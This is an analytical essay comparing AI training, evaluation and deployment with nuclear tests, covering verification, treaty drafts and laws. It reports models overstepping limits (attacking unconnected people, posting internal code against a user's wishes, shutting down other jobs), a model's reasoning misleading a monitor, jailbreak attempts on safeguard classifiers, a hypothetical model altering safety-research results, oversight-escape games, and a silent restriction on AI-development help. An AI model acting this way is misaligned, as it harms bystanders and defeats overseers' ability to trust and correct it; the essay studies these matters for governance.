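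AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing about two months later. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter internet controls and live monitoring among the changes. The institute had already decided to require a specific justification for internet access. AISI (2026) later wrote that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

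The Australian government has also issued guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, for higher-risk tests. It covers tests in which a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and tests with reduced safeguards. This class is broader than tests with live internet access, and it includes most serious evaluations of hacking ability. A legal restriction on the whole class would come close to the general ban described in the objection, but one limited to tests with live internet access would allow much more testing.

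Even a narrow restriction can make an evaluation less realistic. AISI allowed internet access because real attackers have it, and a model without it may score lower than it would in criminal hands. Evaluators can copy useful tools into a sealed network beforehand, but they have to guess which ones the model will need. They can also simulate the internet. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how often models attack people unconnected with their task, and found that several other models did the same thing as Mythos 5. Simulations provide weaker evidence when the model recognises them, so a few closely supervised live trials may still be worth allowing.

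Real-time monitoring makes such exceptions more defensible, though it isn't foolproof. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught behaviour like that in the incidents. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated.

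Restricting only live trials seems workable and answers the safety objection fairly well, but it doesn't make evaluation a useful place to limit AI development. Neither Anthropic nor AISI compares its new rules with a nuclear treaty, but the closest match is the 1963 ban, which reduced fallout without stopping weapons development. A rule that confines AI evaluations to sealed networks would similarly protect bystanders while letting developers keep improving their models.

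### How closely evaluation matches a nuclear test

Evaluation is closer to a nuclear test than training is, in that it shows what a finished design does. Evaluators run the model and record the result, as the scientists at Trinity did with their device. The main difference is that a low score is less conclusive than a low yield would be.

A capability evaluation also supplies data for the next design. Anthropic used a new evaluation of biased reasoning to compare training methods, and found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced the bias. Without such an evaluation, a developer can't easily tell whether a change in training helped. Developers can also learn from the loss, the model's behaviour during training and reports from users. Designers of boosted warheads had no comparable substitute for a test, so a ban on evaluations would probably slow the next model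 less than a test ban slows the next warhead.

Evaluation may work better than a nuclear test as a display of strength. Developers and institutes publish scores that customers and governments can compare, and outsiders can test a released model without its maker's help. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, this way and estimated that they matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. No nuclear power could test a rival's warhead to measure its yield. However, a developer can also keep its results private, and then nobody else learns anything from the evaluation.

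Finally, evaluation resembles a nuclear test in that a usable system can exist without it, which isn't true of training. A developer can skip evaluation and still have a working model, as South Africa had bombs without a known test. But South Africa had to settle for a bulky and inefficient design, whereas skipping evaluation doesn't mean settling for a weaker model, since the weights are the same whether or not anyone has tested them.

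## Systems in use: the case for first deployment

Evaluators can't fully reproduce the conditions in which people will use a model. Once deployed, a model handles real files and requests no tester thought of, and some people keep trying to get round its safeguards. If a nuclear test is when designers find out what their device really does, first deployment could reasonably be called its AI counterpart. Release also lets rivals try the model themselves.

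### Four kinds of deployment

A developer can put a model to work in four main ways, which differ in how much it can take back.

| Kind | Who can use the model | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Its own staff and automated systems | It can stop using the model, but must find and repair anything the model has damaged |
| Limited release | Selected outside organisations | It can withdraw access, but not what those organisations have learned |
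| Public release as a service | Anyone with an account | It can withdraw access or tighten the safeguards, but can't retrieve the model's outputs |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Almost nothing |

Lost outputs matter because a rival can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. A rival that has collected enough outputs keeps the benefit after the stronger model goes offline.

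Anthropic showed in June 2026 that a company can reverse a public release quickly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order the company received on 12 June, three days after launching Claude Fable 5. The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would have done little about copies people had already downloaded.

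### The release of Mythos

Anthropic took its Mythos class of models from internal use to public release in fifteen weeks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version widely on 24 February. The company announced the model on 7 April but decided against general release, mainly because of its hacking ability. Instead, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave about 50 companies and other organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in important software.

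Anthropic already knew a good deal about Mythos Preview before its limited release. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. AISI's controlled trials gave similar evidence of the model's ability. The limited release was therefore unlike the Trinity test, before which nobody could be confident that the device would work.

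Use by outside organisations did show how many flaws the model could find across their code. By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that checking, disclosing and repairing the flaws had become the bottleneck, and announces access for about 150 more organisations.

It was harder to say how much of this was due to a better model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. On an index built from about fifteen benchmarks, mostly about exploits, Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). The evidence on finding flaws came mostly from real use and was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its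 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits, so the organisations may simply have searched much harder.

Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the practical gain in finding flaws probably lies more in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Controlled trials gave the clearer answer here, because in real use the model and the spending had changed at the same time. This counts against the idea that only deployment shows what a model can do.

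The public release on 9 June tested the safeguards instead. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for such a release. At the launch, it said its safeguards were now robust enough. Outside testers had searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, although AISI had made progress towards one.

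The June order came after Amazon researchers reported a narrower way round the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the report revealed no special danger, since several weaker models could find the same flaws and every model the company tried could produce the one exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but its comparison is specific enough for others to check. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

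A released model's behavior can therefore change from week to week while its weights stay the same. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that a score measured with the classifiers turned on describes "a moving target", because Anthropic can adjust them at any time.

### When the first user is the developer

Before Mythos Preview went into wide internal use, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of its alignment, the first time it had done this, to get some assurance that the model wouldn't damage the company's systems. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, note that by Anthropic's account, the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The tasks that worried the company most were long ones on a live network, and a day was too short to try them out.

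Early versions of the model publicly posted internal code against a user's wishes and shut down other evaluation jobs when asked to end one. Nearly all the severe incidents involved these early versions, and Anthropic describes the final version as greatly improved. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that developers should rely less on pre-deployment trials and more on staged releases with live monitoring. Their evidence is some of the best for treating deployment as the test, but the relevant deployment was internal, so a rule that applied only to public release would have taken effect more than three months too late.

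A model used internally for AI research could also tamper with the developer's systems in ways that cause harm much later. In its risk assessment for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives the example of a model altering the results of safety research. If nobody noticed, the company might rely on the false results when deciding to release a later model, and withdrawing the first model would not correct those results.

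The model may also speed up work on its successors, which a warhead cannot do. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for this if it helps to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

Checking so much automated work is difficult. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no literature on how people could oversee the large volumes of code and experiments that AI systems now produce. "Scalable oversight" methods let limited or weaker supervisors check stronger systems, but the paper finds no documented case of a leading laboratory using them in production.

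Anthropic also restricted this kind of work by outsiders. It designed Fable 5 to give less effective help with developing frontier language models, with no notice to the user. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the model's documentation, and Willison (2026) describes a "huge outcry" over it. Two days after the launch, the company said it would make the restriction visible.

### Tegmark's calculation

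Max Tegmark wants AI companies to do their own version of the atmospheric-ignition calculation before they release a superintelligent system. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Tegmark calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. He calls the chance of losing control the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime bomb project. Compton said in 1959 that the odds of a runaway reaction had been slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark's own paper gives the figure as 3 × 10⁻⁵, about 90 times higher, and calls the story apocryphal.

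In that paper, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a usually more capable Houdini, which tries to escape it. Each player has an Elo rating, the kind of score that ranks chess players. The Guard's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Here H and G are the two players' ratings at the game. The researchers assume that a model can't play below some level of general ability, that its skill then rises linearly with ability, and that above a higher level, more ability doesn't help. They took their measure of general ability from a public chatbot leaderboard.

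Language models then played four games:

- **Mafia:** villagers try to identify a killer among them.
- **Debate:** a judge chooses between two opposing debaters.
- **Backdoor Code:** one model hides malicious behaviour in a program and another looks for it.
- **Wargames:** an AI tries to escape from a fictional company in a role-play.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 points stronger in general ability than its first overseer. Their estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

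The paper's main text gives no 90% figure for superintelligence. Tegmark may have had in mind the failure rates in the last two games, which are about 90%. The formula alone also produces a similar number. If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, and skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, a 400-point gap gives the Guard one chance in eleven, a failure rate of 91%. A 200-point gap gives 76%, and an 800-point gap gives 99%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the size of the gap, and nobody knows what a superintelligence would score.

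It also depends on the assumptions that the fitted lines continue beyond the models that played the games, and that models told to deceive behave like models that deceive without being told to. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified and call the work a first small step. They propose using the method, once researchers have tried it in more realistic settings, to estimate the risk of losing control.

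The calculation is much weaker than the one in LA-602, which was based on fairly well-understood physics. No comparable theory describes how a superintelligent system might escape control. But Tegmark's proposal doesn't depend on the 90% figure. A company that can't show that the risk is low has a reason to wait, whether its best guess is 90% or 5%.

Tegmark compares release to the Trinity test. However, a system that could escape human control might do so while only its developer was using it. The calculation of that risk would therefore have to come before internal deployment, and perhaps before training ends.

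### One attempt or many

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers will get no second attempt. In their account, engineers can survive their mistakes and learn from them only until an AI system is able to overpower humanity, after which one serious mistake could kill everyone. Engineers therefore have to develop their safety methods on weaker systems, then rely on those methods for the first time with a system that could win if it turned against its makers.

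A trial can't remove this difficulty, because the system is dangerous only if it has a real chance of winning, and a trial that gives it that chance is already as dangerous as use. The test and the first use of such a system would therefore be the same event. The nuclear parallel is the question of whether a detonation would ignite the atmosphere, rather than ordinary warhead testing, where designers could try again after a device failed.

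The opposing view is that developers can approach dangerous levels of ability gradually, learning from each model before they deploy a stronger one. In April, Anthropic said it would do this by refining its new safeguards on a less risky model before applying them to the Mythos class. The history of Mythos Preview gives this view some support, because staff saw reckless behaviour in early versions while it was still containable, and later versions behaved better.

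Yet Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, accounted for most of the misconduct in AISI's July tests, so the lessons had only partly carried over. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic warns that without further progress, its current methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic behaviour in much more advanced systems.

Engels and colleagues' model helps show when small steps would be useful. In it, a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Suppose a Guard would beat a Houdini of equal general ability by ten games to one, but has to control one 800 points stronger. In a single step, it would succeed 9% of the time. Four steps of 200 points each would raise that to 33%. If the Guard had no advantage at equal ability, a single step would succeed only 1% of the time, and smaller steps would slightly lower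 the chance of success.

Gradual progress would therefore help in this model only if overseers had the advantage over AI systems of equal ability, and even a 33% chance of keeping control would be terrible. The risk would also accumulate with each new generation of AI. If each one carried a 10% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control would fall below half after seven generations.

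The disagreement is about whether the behaviour of systems that can't overpower people is a good guide to the behaviour of systems that can. Experience since February 2026 shows that developers learn from failures they survive. It can't show whether those lessons will hold for the kind of system Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because nobody has deployed one.

### Deployment as fielding

Test bans leave countries free to deploy weapons they already trust. Putting an AI model into service resembles putting warheads on submarines, which happens after the test. A government that wants to limit model releases would find a better precedent in the 1991 limit on deployed warheads than in any test ban.

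This objection is convincing for public release. Anthropic finished its main trials of Fable 5 before launching it as a product. When the government intervened, the company complained about "recalling a commercial model", which is how a manufacturer talks about something already in service. Release even goes further than fielding a warhead in one respect, because customers use a released model from the first day, while almost no deployed warhead is ever detonated against an enemy.

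This argument is less convincing for limited release and early internal use, which are partly experiments. Anthropic said it would use its findings on Mythos Preview to inform the release of later models, and the Glasswing partners agreed to share what they learned where they could. But the release was also a deployment, since the partners were doing real security work and Anthropic set a price for continued access once their credits ran out.

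A ban on deployment would therefore do more than a test ban does. Developers could still train and evaluate new models, but they would lose the income from those models and some of the evidence about their behavior. If the ban covered internal use, developers would also lose the models' help with research, and development might slow considerably. A ban on public release alone would have a much smaller effect on a company with enough money to keep going.

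### Deployment and the nuclear record

As a test of whether a design works, deployment is most useful for showing what trials are too short or artificial to show, such as how a system behaves over long tasks. It also shows how well safeguards hold up. It is less useful for measuring a particular ability, because nobody controls the conditions.

Deployment supplies data for later systems, though the kind of data depends on who uses the model. Anthropic keeps business customers' traffic with Mythos-class models for 30 days to improve its defences, but says it will not train new Claude models on that traffic. Internal use contributes more directly to the next design, because the model can do some of the research.

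Deployment can also do more harm than training or evaluation. Bravo's fallout was a side effect of an experiment, whereas a released model may do damage because a user asked it to. That kind of harm corresponds to using a nuclear weapon in war, which makes deployment look less like a test.

Public release is a better display of strength than a nuclear test because rivals can use the model themselves, whereas a nuclear test only shows them that a weapon works. Rivals may also be able to copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which one of Fable 5's classifiers is meant to prevent. Unlike public release, internal deployment can stay secret. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it.

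Those six weeks also show that a developer can have a usable model without releasing it. It could even leave the model unused, as a country can keep warheads in storage, but it would then get little in return for the cost of training.

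## Comparisons by arms-control scholars: detection and the limits of the analogy

Outsiders can detect most nuclear explosions without the testing country's help. Underground explosions send out seismic waves, explosions in the sea or the atmosphere make sound waves that travel long distances, and radioactive gases and particles can drift across borders. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, lists 337 facilities in the 1996 treaty's monitoring system. Very small or muffled explosions may escape detection, as the dispute over China's alleged test shows, but a test large enough to prove a new thermonuclear design would be very hard to hide.

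Nothing a developer does before release produces a signal comparable to that of a nuclear test. Training, evaluation and internal use all take place inside data centres, often on the same chips.

### What outsiders can see of a training run

A frontier data centre is hard to hide because, as Daley points out, it needs a lot of power, cooling and networking, and it depends on a concentrated supply chain for chips. But an outsider who finds the building still doesn't know whether the chips are training a forbidden model, serving customers or analysing intelligence, whereas a seismometer records a forbidden nuclear test directly. To check that a training run stayed under a cap, a monitor might want to know how many chips the site has, how it connects them, how heavily it uses them and what the training job involves.

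A low cap on training compute makes a forbidden run harder to detect. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 160 H100 chips would reach their cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 73 days. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so the chips would need up to about 112 kilowatts, roughly the average electricity use of 90 American homes. That would be hard to detect by satellite. If the cap were 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer would need 16,000 chips and 11 megawatts to reach it in the same time, and outsiders would be much more likely to notice. The lower cap therefore stops more models, but enforcing it depends more on knowing where the chips are.

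*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report, suggests that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to check that none leave, or that the chips could report their location. Inspections could start immediately, but only at sites the inspectors were allowed to enter. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a system for rival states to check each other's computation, doesn't solve the problem of secret sites. Its author accepts that the system could fail if a government and its companies built data centres that the other side didn't know about, and considers this more a political problem than a technical one.

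The timing of detection also differs. Monitors can detect a nuclear test only after it has happened, but the country still has to manufacture the weapon, so other governments have time to respond. A frontier training run can last for months, so monitors may be able to catch it in progress. If they don't, the developer has the finished model. Daley writes that detecting a run only after the model has been trained and copied provides "information, not a warning". He wants checks during training, a quick way to challenge a suspicious run, and graduated penalties. But 1,600 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, which leaves little time for a challenge.

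### What outsiders can see of evaluation and deployment

Evaluations are harder to detect than training runs because they need only a tiny fraction of the computation and look like ordinary use of the model from outside. Even some evaluations that reached real companies' systems in 2026 were discovered only because Anthropic searched its own records. A ban on evaluation would be almost impossible to enforce without close access to the developer. A duty to evaluate would be easier to check, because the developer could prove compliance by handing over its results.

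Outsiders would still have to decide whether to believe those results. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes developers checking a system they control from outsiders judging a system that someone else runs. The outsiders face all the same technical problems, as well as problems of trust and incomplete information. If a rule limited how capable a model could be, a developer would also have a reason to evaluate it badly, since weak prompts and a small computing budget would lower the score.

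Arms control offers little help in verifying how an AI model will behave, because its inspectors mostly measured physical objects. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* cites two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which had identical first stages. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned only the SS-20, so the two sides needed a way to tell the missiles apart. That problem was awkward but concerned hardware, whereas no measurement of the chips can show what an AI model will do.

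Public release needs no detection, but a company can keep internal deployment secret, as happened at first with Mythos Preview. Proving which version of a model is running might partly solve this problem, and *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting about AI verification, describes such proof as feasible with current methods. A company that had promised to wait before using a new model for research could then show that a particular system still ran the old one. But the proof would cover only the systems the company chose to show, and the new model could be running elsewhere.

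A large training run is therefore easier to police than an evaluation or internal use of a model, but much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion large enough to matter for a new thermonuclear design.

### The case that checks could work

Mauricio Baker's 2023 study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, made the early case for optimism. Baker examined how governments had verified three groups of nuclear agreements: nonproliferation agreements, limits on US and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. The strongest verification system in each group had no known major failures and had detected the few known attempts at serious cheating.

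This record is encouraging, but it covers only a few known attempts and would omit any violation that nobody discovered. Early inspections against the spread of nuclear weapons concentrated on sites that countries had declared, and they repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite the inspections, which led governments to strengthen them considerably. An AI agreement that inspected only declared data centres would have the same weakness as those early inspections.

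Baker focuses on training with thousands of specialised chips and proposes verifying it through mechanisms built into the chips. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, each of the main obstacles would be no worse than one governments had already overcome.

- **Secrecy:** Countries might have to reveal where their data centres are. But nearly all countries have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.
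- **Cost:** Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres used for large-scale AI development would cost no more than, or about the same as, existing inspections against the spread of nuclear weapons.
- **Lack of precedent:** Governments could start with a limited system and expand it. The strongest nuclear systems all followed weaker ones, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before they inspected long-range ones.

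Much depends on whether somebody develops chip checks that protect secrets, resist tampering and don't cost too much, and whether governments build an initial verification system before they urgently need a complete one. Baker also expected governments to be willing to spend less on verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while they gave AI security a low priority.

One of Baker's example rules would require developers to stop training a large model if its hacking ability reached a certain level on an objective benchmark. This rule doesn't fit neatly into any single stage, because monitors would have to know that the run was taking place and also trust an evaluation of the unfinished model. No test ban worked like this, since nobody can stop an explosion partway through to measure it.

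### Why better checks can make agreement harder

Daley is less confident that inspectors can check AI training without learning too much. His example is an agreement between the United States and China. Each side would declare in advance any training run above a set size on the chips the agreement covered, and could carry it out only under monitoring. The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was doing, without capping the size of runs. Daley considers this weaker than a cap but still useful.

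National laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A jointly run technical body would compare those records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. The final protocol to the 1974 treaty is a close nuclear precedent, though Daley doesn't mention it. It let each side take on-site measurements of any test the other planned above 50 kilotons. For verification, the training run takes the place of the test in Daley's example.

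Daley begins with Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument about why arms control is rare. The access a government wants in order to be sure that a rival is complying can also reveal weaknesses that the rival's enemies could exploit. The problem is worst when forbidden and permitted activities happen in the same building. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are large, fixed and distinctive, with biotechnology, where a fermenter might produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Daley places AI computing between the two. A training cluster is a large industrial installation, like a silo, but the same chips may do both commercial and military work, much as a fermenter can make different products.

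Even modest records could reveal a lot. A series of reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. Because AI is getting better at extracting such information from old data, a government has to consider what a rival could learn from its records in ten years as well as today.

Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying shares less, so its rival is less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Daley relies here on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which shows that instruments alone never settled how much checking was enough. Opponents of a comprehensive test ban assumed that cheats could easily muffle explosions in underground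 cavities, while supporters emphasised how difficult and risky that would be.

Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. Monitors should be able to confirm that a developer has complied without learning much else, and the developer should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Recent research has reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but Daley says it is still conjecture that monitoring of frontier AI could do the same against a hostile state. Seismic monitoring naturally has a similar property, because seismic waves show the location and approximate size of an explosion but reveal little about how the warhead works.

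Baker and Daley disagree mainly about whether engineers can develop checks that protect secrets well enough. Baker's optimism assumes that they will, and Daley doubts that they can. The nuclear record doesn't settle this, but it suggests that the cycle Daley describes isn't inevitable. The inspection dispute kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty, yet by 1990 each superpower had agreed to allow the other's sensors at its test sites. Some preparation can also come before any agreement. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing ideas later used in the monitoring system for the 1996 treaty, although Daley thinks that would be too slow for AI.

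A separate study from AMC Insights (2026) found that countries tend to verify riskier weapons somewhat more strictly, but not consistently. It concludes that to match checks to an AI system's capabilities, governments could more feasibly add more kinds of check than make inspections more intrusive. Several light checks might reduce the spying problem, though Daley's point about combining data applies to them too.

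### Checking a civilian programme or checking a rival

Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, distinguish two purposes of nuclear verification that they say writers on AI often confuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civilian nuclear programmes really are civilian, and its main job is to detect quickly any diversion of enough material for a weapon. Arms-control verification checks whether countries are keeping promises they made to each other, such as a limit on warheads or a ban on tests. It can be very intrusive, as under the INF Treaty, or entirely remote, as with the monitoring network for the 1996 test-ban treaty.

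Lawfare makes a similar distinction for AI. Governments might want evidence that civilian AI resources are not being used for military purposes, or evidence that nobody is building a particular kind of AI, such as superintelligence. The first resembles the IAEA's work, and the second is closer to arms control.

A training cap between rival countries has the purpose of arms control, but most proposals for checking it use the IAEA's methods, with inventories, cameras and inspectors at declared sites. This weakens the test-ban precedent, because test-ban monitoring has succeeded from a distance, whereas checks on training would need access to the chips or the buildings. *If you can't trust then verify* says the comparison between nuclear arms control and computer verification depends mainly on tracking a single scarce resource, fissile material in one case and chips in the other. The comparison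 is therefore with making weapons rather than testing them.

Chips are also harder to account for than fissile material. If a country diverts plutonium from a reactor programme, inspectors may find that some is missing, but a secret training run uses up no chips. Inspectors can count chips to work out how much training a country is capable of, but they need records of how the chips were used to determine how much training took place.

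Panda and McKeon think politics has held back nuclear verification more than technology has, and they expect the same for AI. By their argument, Baker's technical preparations, such as better chip checks, might make an agreement possible but wouldn't make governments want one.

### The view that no stage matches

Some specialists doubt that nuclear weapons are a good model for AI at all. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that a nuclear framework raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. She quotes a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, who write that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the "public release of a generally usable,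 improvable, and potentially transformative capability".

Their sentence is a strong objection to treating public release as the test, because nobody tests a nuclear weapon by giving it to customers. Gibbons adds that the harm from AI comes later, when people misuse a deployed model on a large scale, whereas a nuclear weapon does its damage directly. But neither point rules out treating the training run or the evaluation as the test, because both take place before the public has access.

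AI's civilian uses are a broader difficulty for the analogy. A frontier model may write software, teach children and help with research, so society loses more from a limit on training than from a limit on nuclear tests. The best reply is that the treaties of 1963 and 1976 restricted peaceful nuclear explosions too, so a rule can cover an activity whatever its purpose. That meets the objection in principle, but the loss to society remains. Few industries depended on peaceful nuclear explosions, while companies are investing enormous sums in AI.

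Private ownership looks like another fundamental difference. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, writes that private companies, not governments, supply most of the investment and intellectual property in AI. He cites an estimate of $14 quadrillion for the business opportunity but stresses its uncertainty. The Manhattan Project also used companies such as Chrysler and DuPont, but the federal government was in charge, as the South China Morning Post points out. Gibbons sees one useful parallel, which is that heads of AI companies can make decisions that might eventually harm millions of people, much as a US president alone can order a nuclear launch.

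But private ownership doesn't defeat any of the three matches, because it affects whom a rule has to bind, not which stage the rule restricts. In Daley's example, each country imposes the agreement on its companies through national law, and Baker notes that nuclear verification also had to restrict corporate activity. The US order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 shows that a government can stop a company from offering a model. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than creating international frameworks. That is a good reason to begin with national law, but a national law must also specify which stage it restricts.

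Another objection is that AI improves continuously, with no single threshold like the first atomic explosion. So far, this defeats the comparison with Trinity as a historic event, though Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* raises the possibility that superintelligence could still give a sudden advantage to whoever reaches it first. A match with routine testing doesn't need a historic threshold. But the objection does defeat a match between large training runs and the zero-yield standard, because training has no comparable natural boundary. It has less force against evaluation or release, which developers do at particular times.

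The hardest objection to answer is that people can copy AI models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that nobody can contain an open model once people have downloaded it. The Bulletin also gives the best reply, which is that AI and nuclear weapons both need finite physical inputs, since even a copied model needs chips to run.

The reply holds better for large-scale use than for a single dangerous copy. At two bytes per parameter, the 140 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example's 70-billion-parameter model would fit in the memory of two H100s with 80 gigabytes each. At the price Scher and colleagues give, those two chips would cost about $62,500, a far lower barrier than obtaining a supply of plutonium.

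None of the three stages fully matches a nuclear test, because AI models can be copied and so don't require the slow and expensive production that follows a test. This difference matters most for training, which creates the model that others can copy.

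## Laws and treaty drafts: which stage each one restricts

Because a trained model is easy to copy, the strictest treaty drafts try to prevent it from being created. The laws now in force are much milder, allowing training runs but using their size to decide which developers have to assess and report risks.

### Treaty drafts that begin at training

Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues divides training runs into three bands. A developer may carry out a run of up to 10²² FLOP without approval, which is enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on almost 240 billion tokens. Before a run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, it must submit its code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and it may use only training techniques from an approved list. The draft forbids runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, though the body that administers the agreement could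 make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medicine. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the thresholds immediately for up to thirty days.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training. Scher and colleagues intend it for models that already exist when the agreement takes effect, but the article covers any post-training run. A developer that legally pre-trained a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP could not then post-train it with 2 × 10²³ FLOP, even though the total would be well under the main cap.

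The draft treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build a superintelligence, so inspectors wouldn't have to work out what the developer intended. The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions similarly avoided questions of intent by classifying explosions based on where they took place.

Developers could keep running existing models in existing data centres as long as monitors could check what the chips were doing. Otherwise the chips would have to stay off. The agreement's Executive Council, which would start with the United States and China as its only members, could also limit how many AI chips factories made each year, adding a quantitative limit to the qualitative limit on training. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

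An earlier draft treaty, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), set its main threshold at the same 10²⁴ FLOP but forbade much more. Governments would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the threshold. They would also rehearse halting a training run and cutting off access to a model already in service.

The difference matters most for models that already exist. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the owner of a model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP could keep running it, while under Miotti's, the owner would have to give it up. Test bans let countries keep their existing weapons. Miotti's treaty is therefore closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the agreements it draws on, which requires countries to destroy their chemical weapons. A treaty's FLOP threshold doesn't show which stage the treaty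 restricts.

### Laws that use training size as a trigger

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, so the duty can arise before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may classify models below the threshold as systemic risks on other grounds.

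The EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. But a developer can train a model of any size without permission.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above it with annual revenue of more than $500 million must publish a safety framework and, when they deploy a new frontier model, a report on it. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law therefore covers internal use, which a rule about public release would miss, but it only requires developers to provide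 information.

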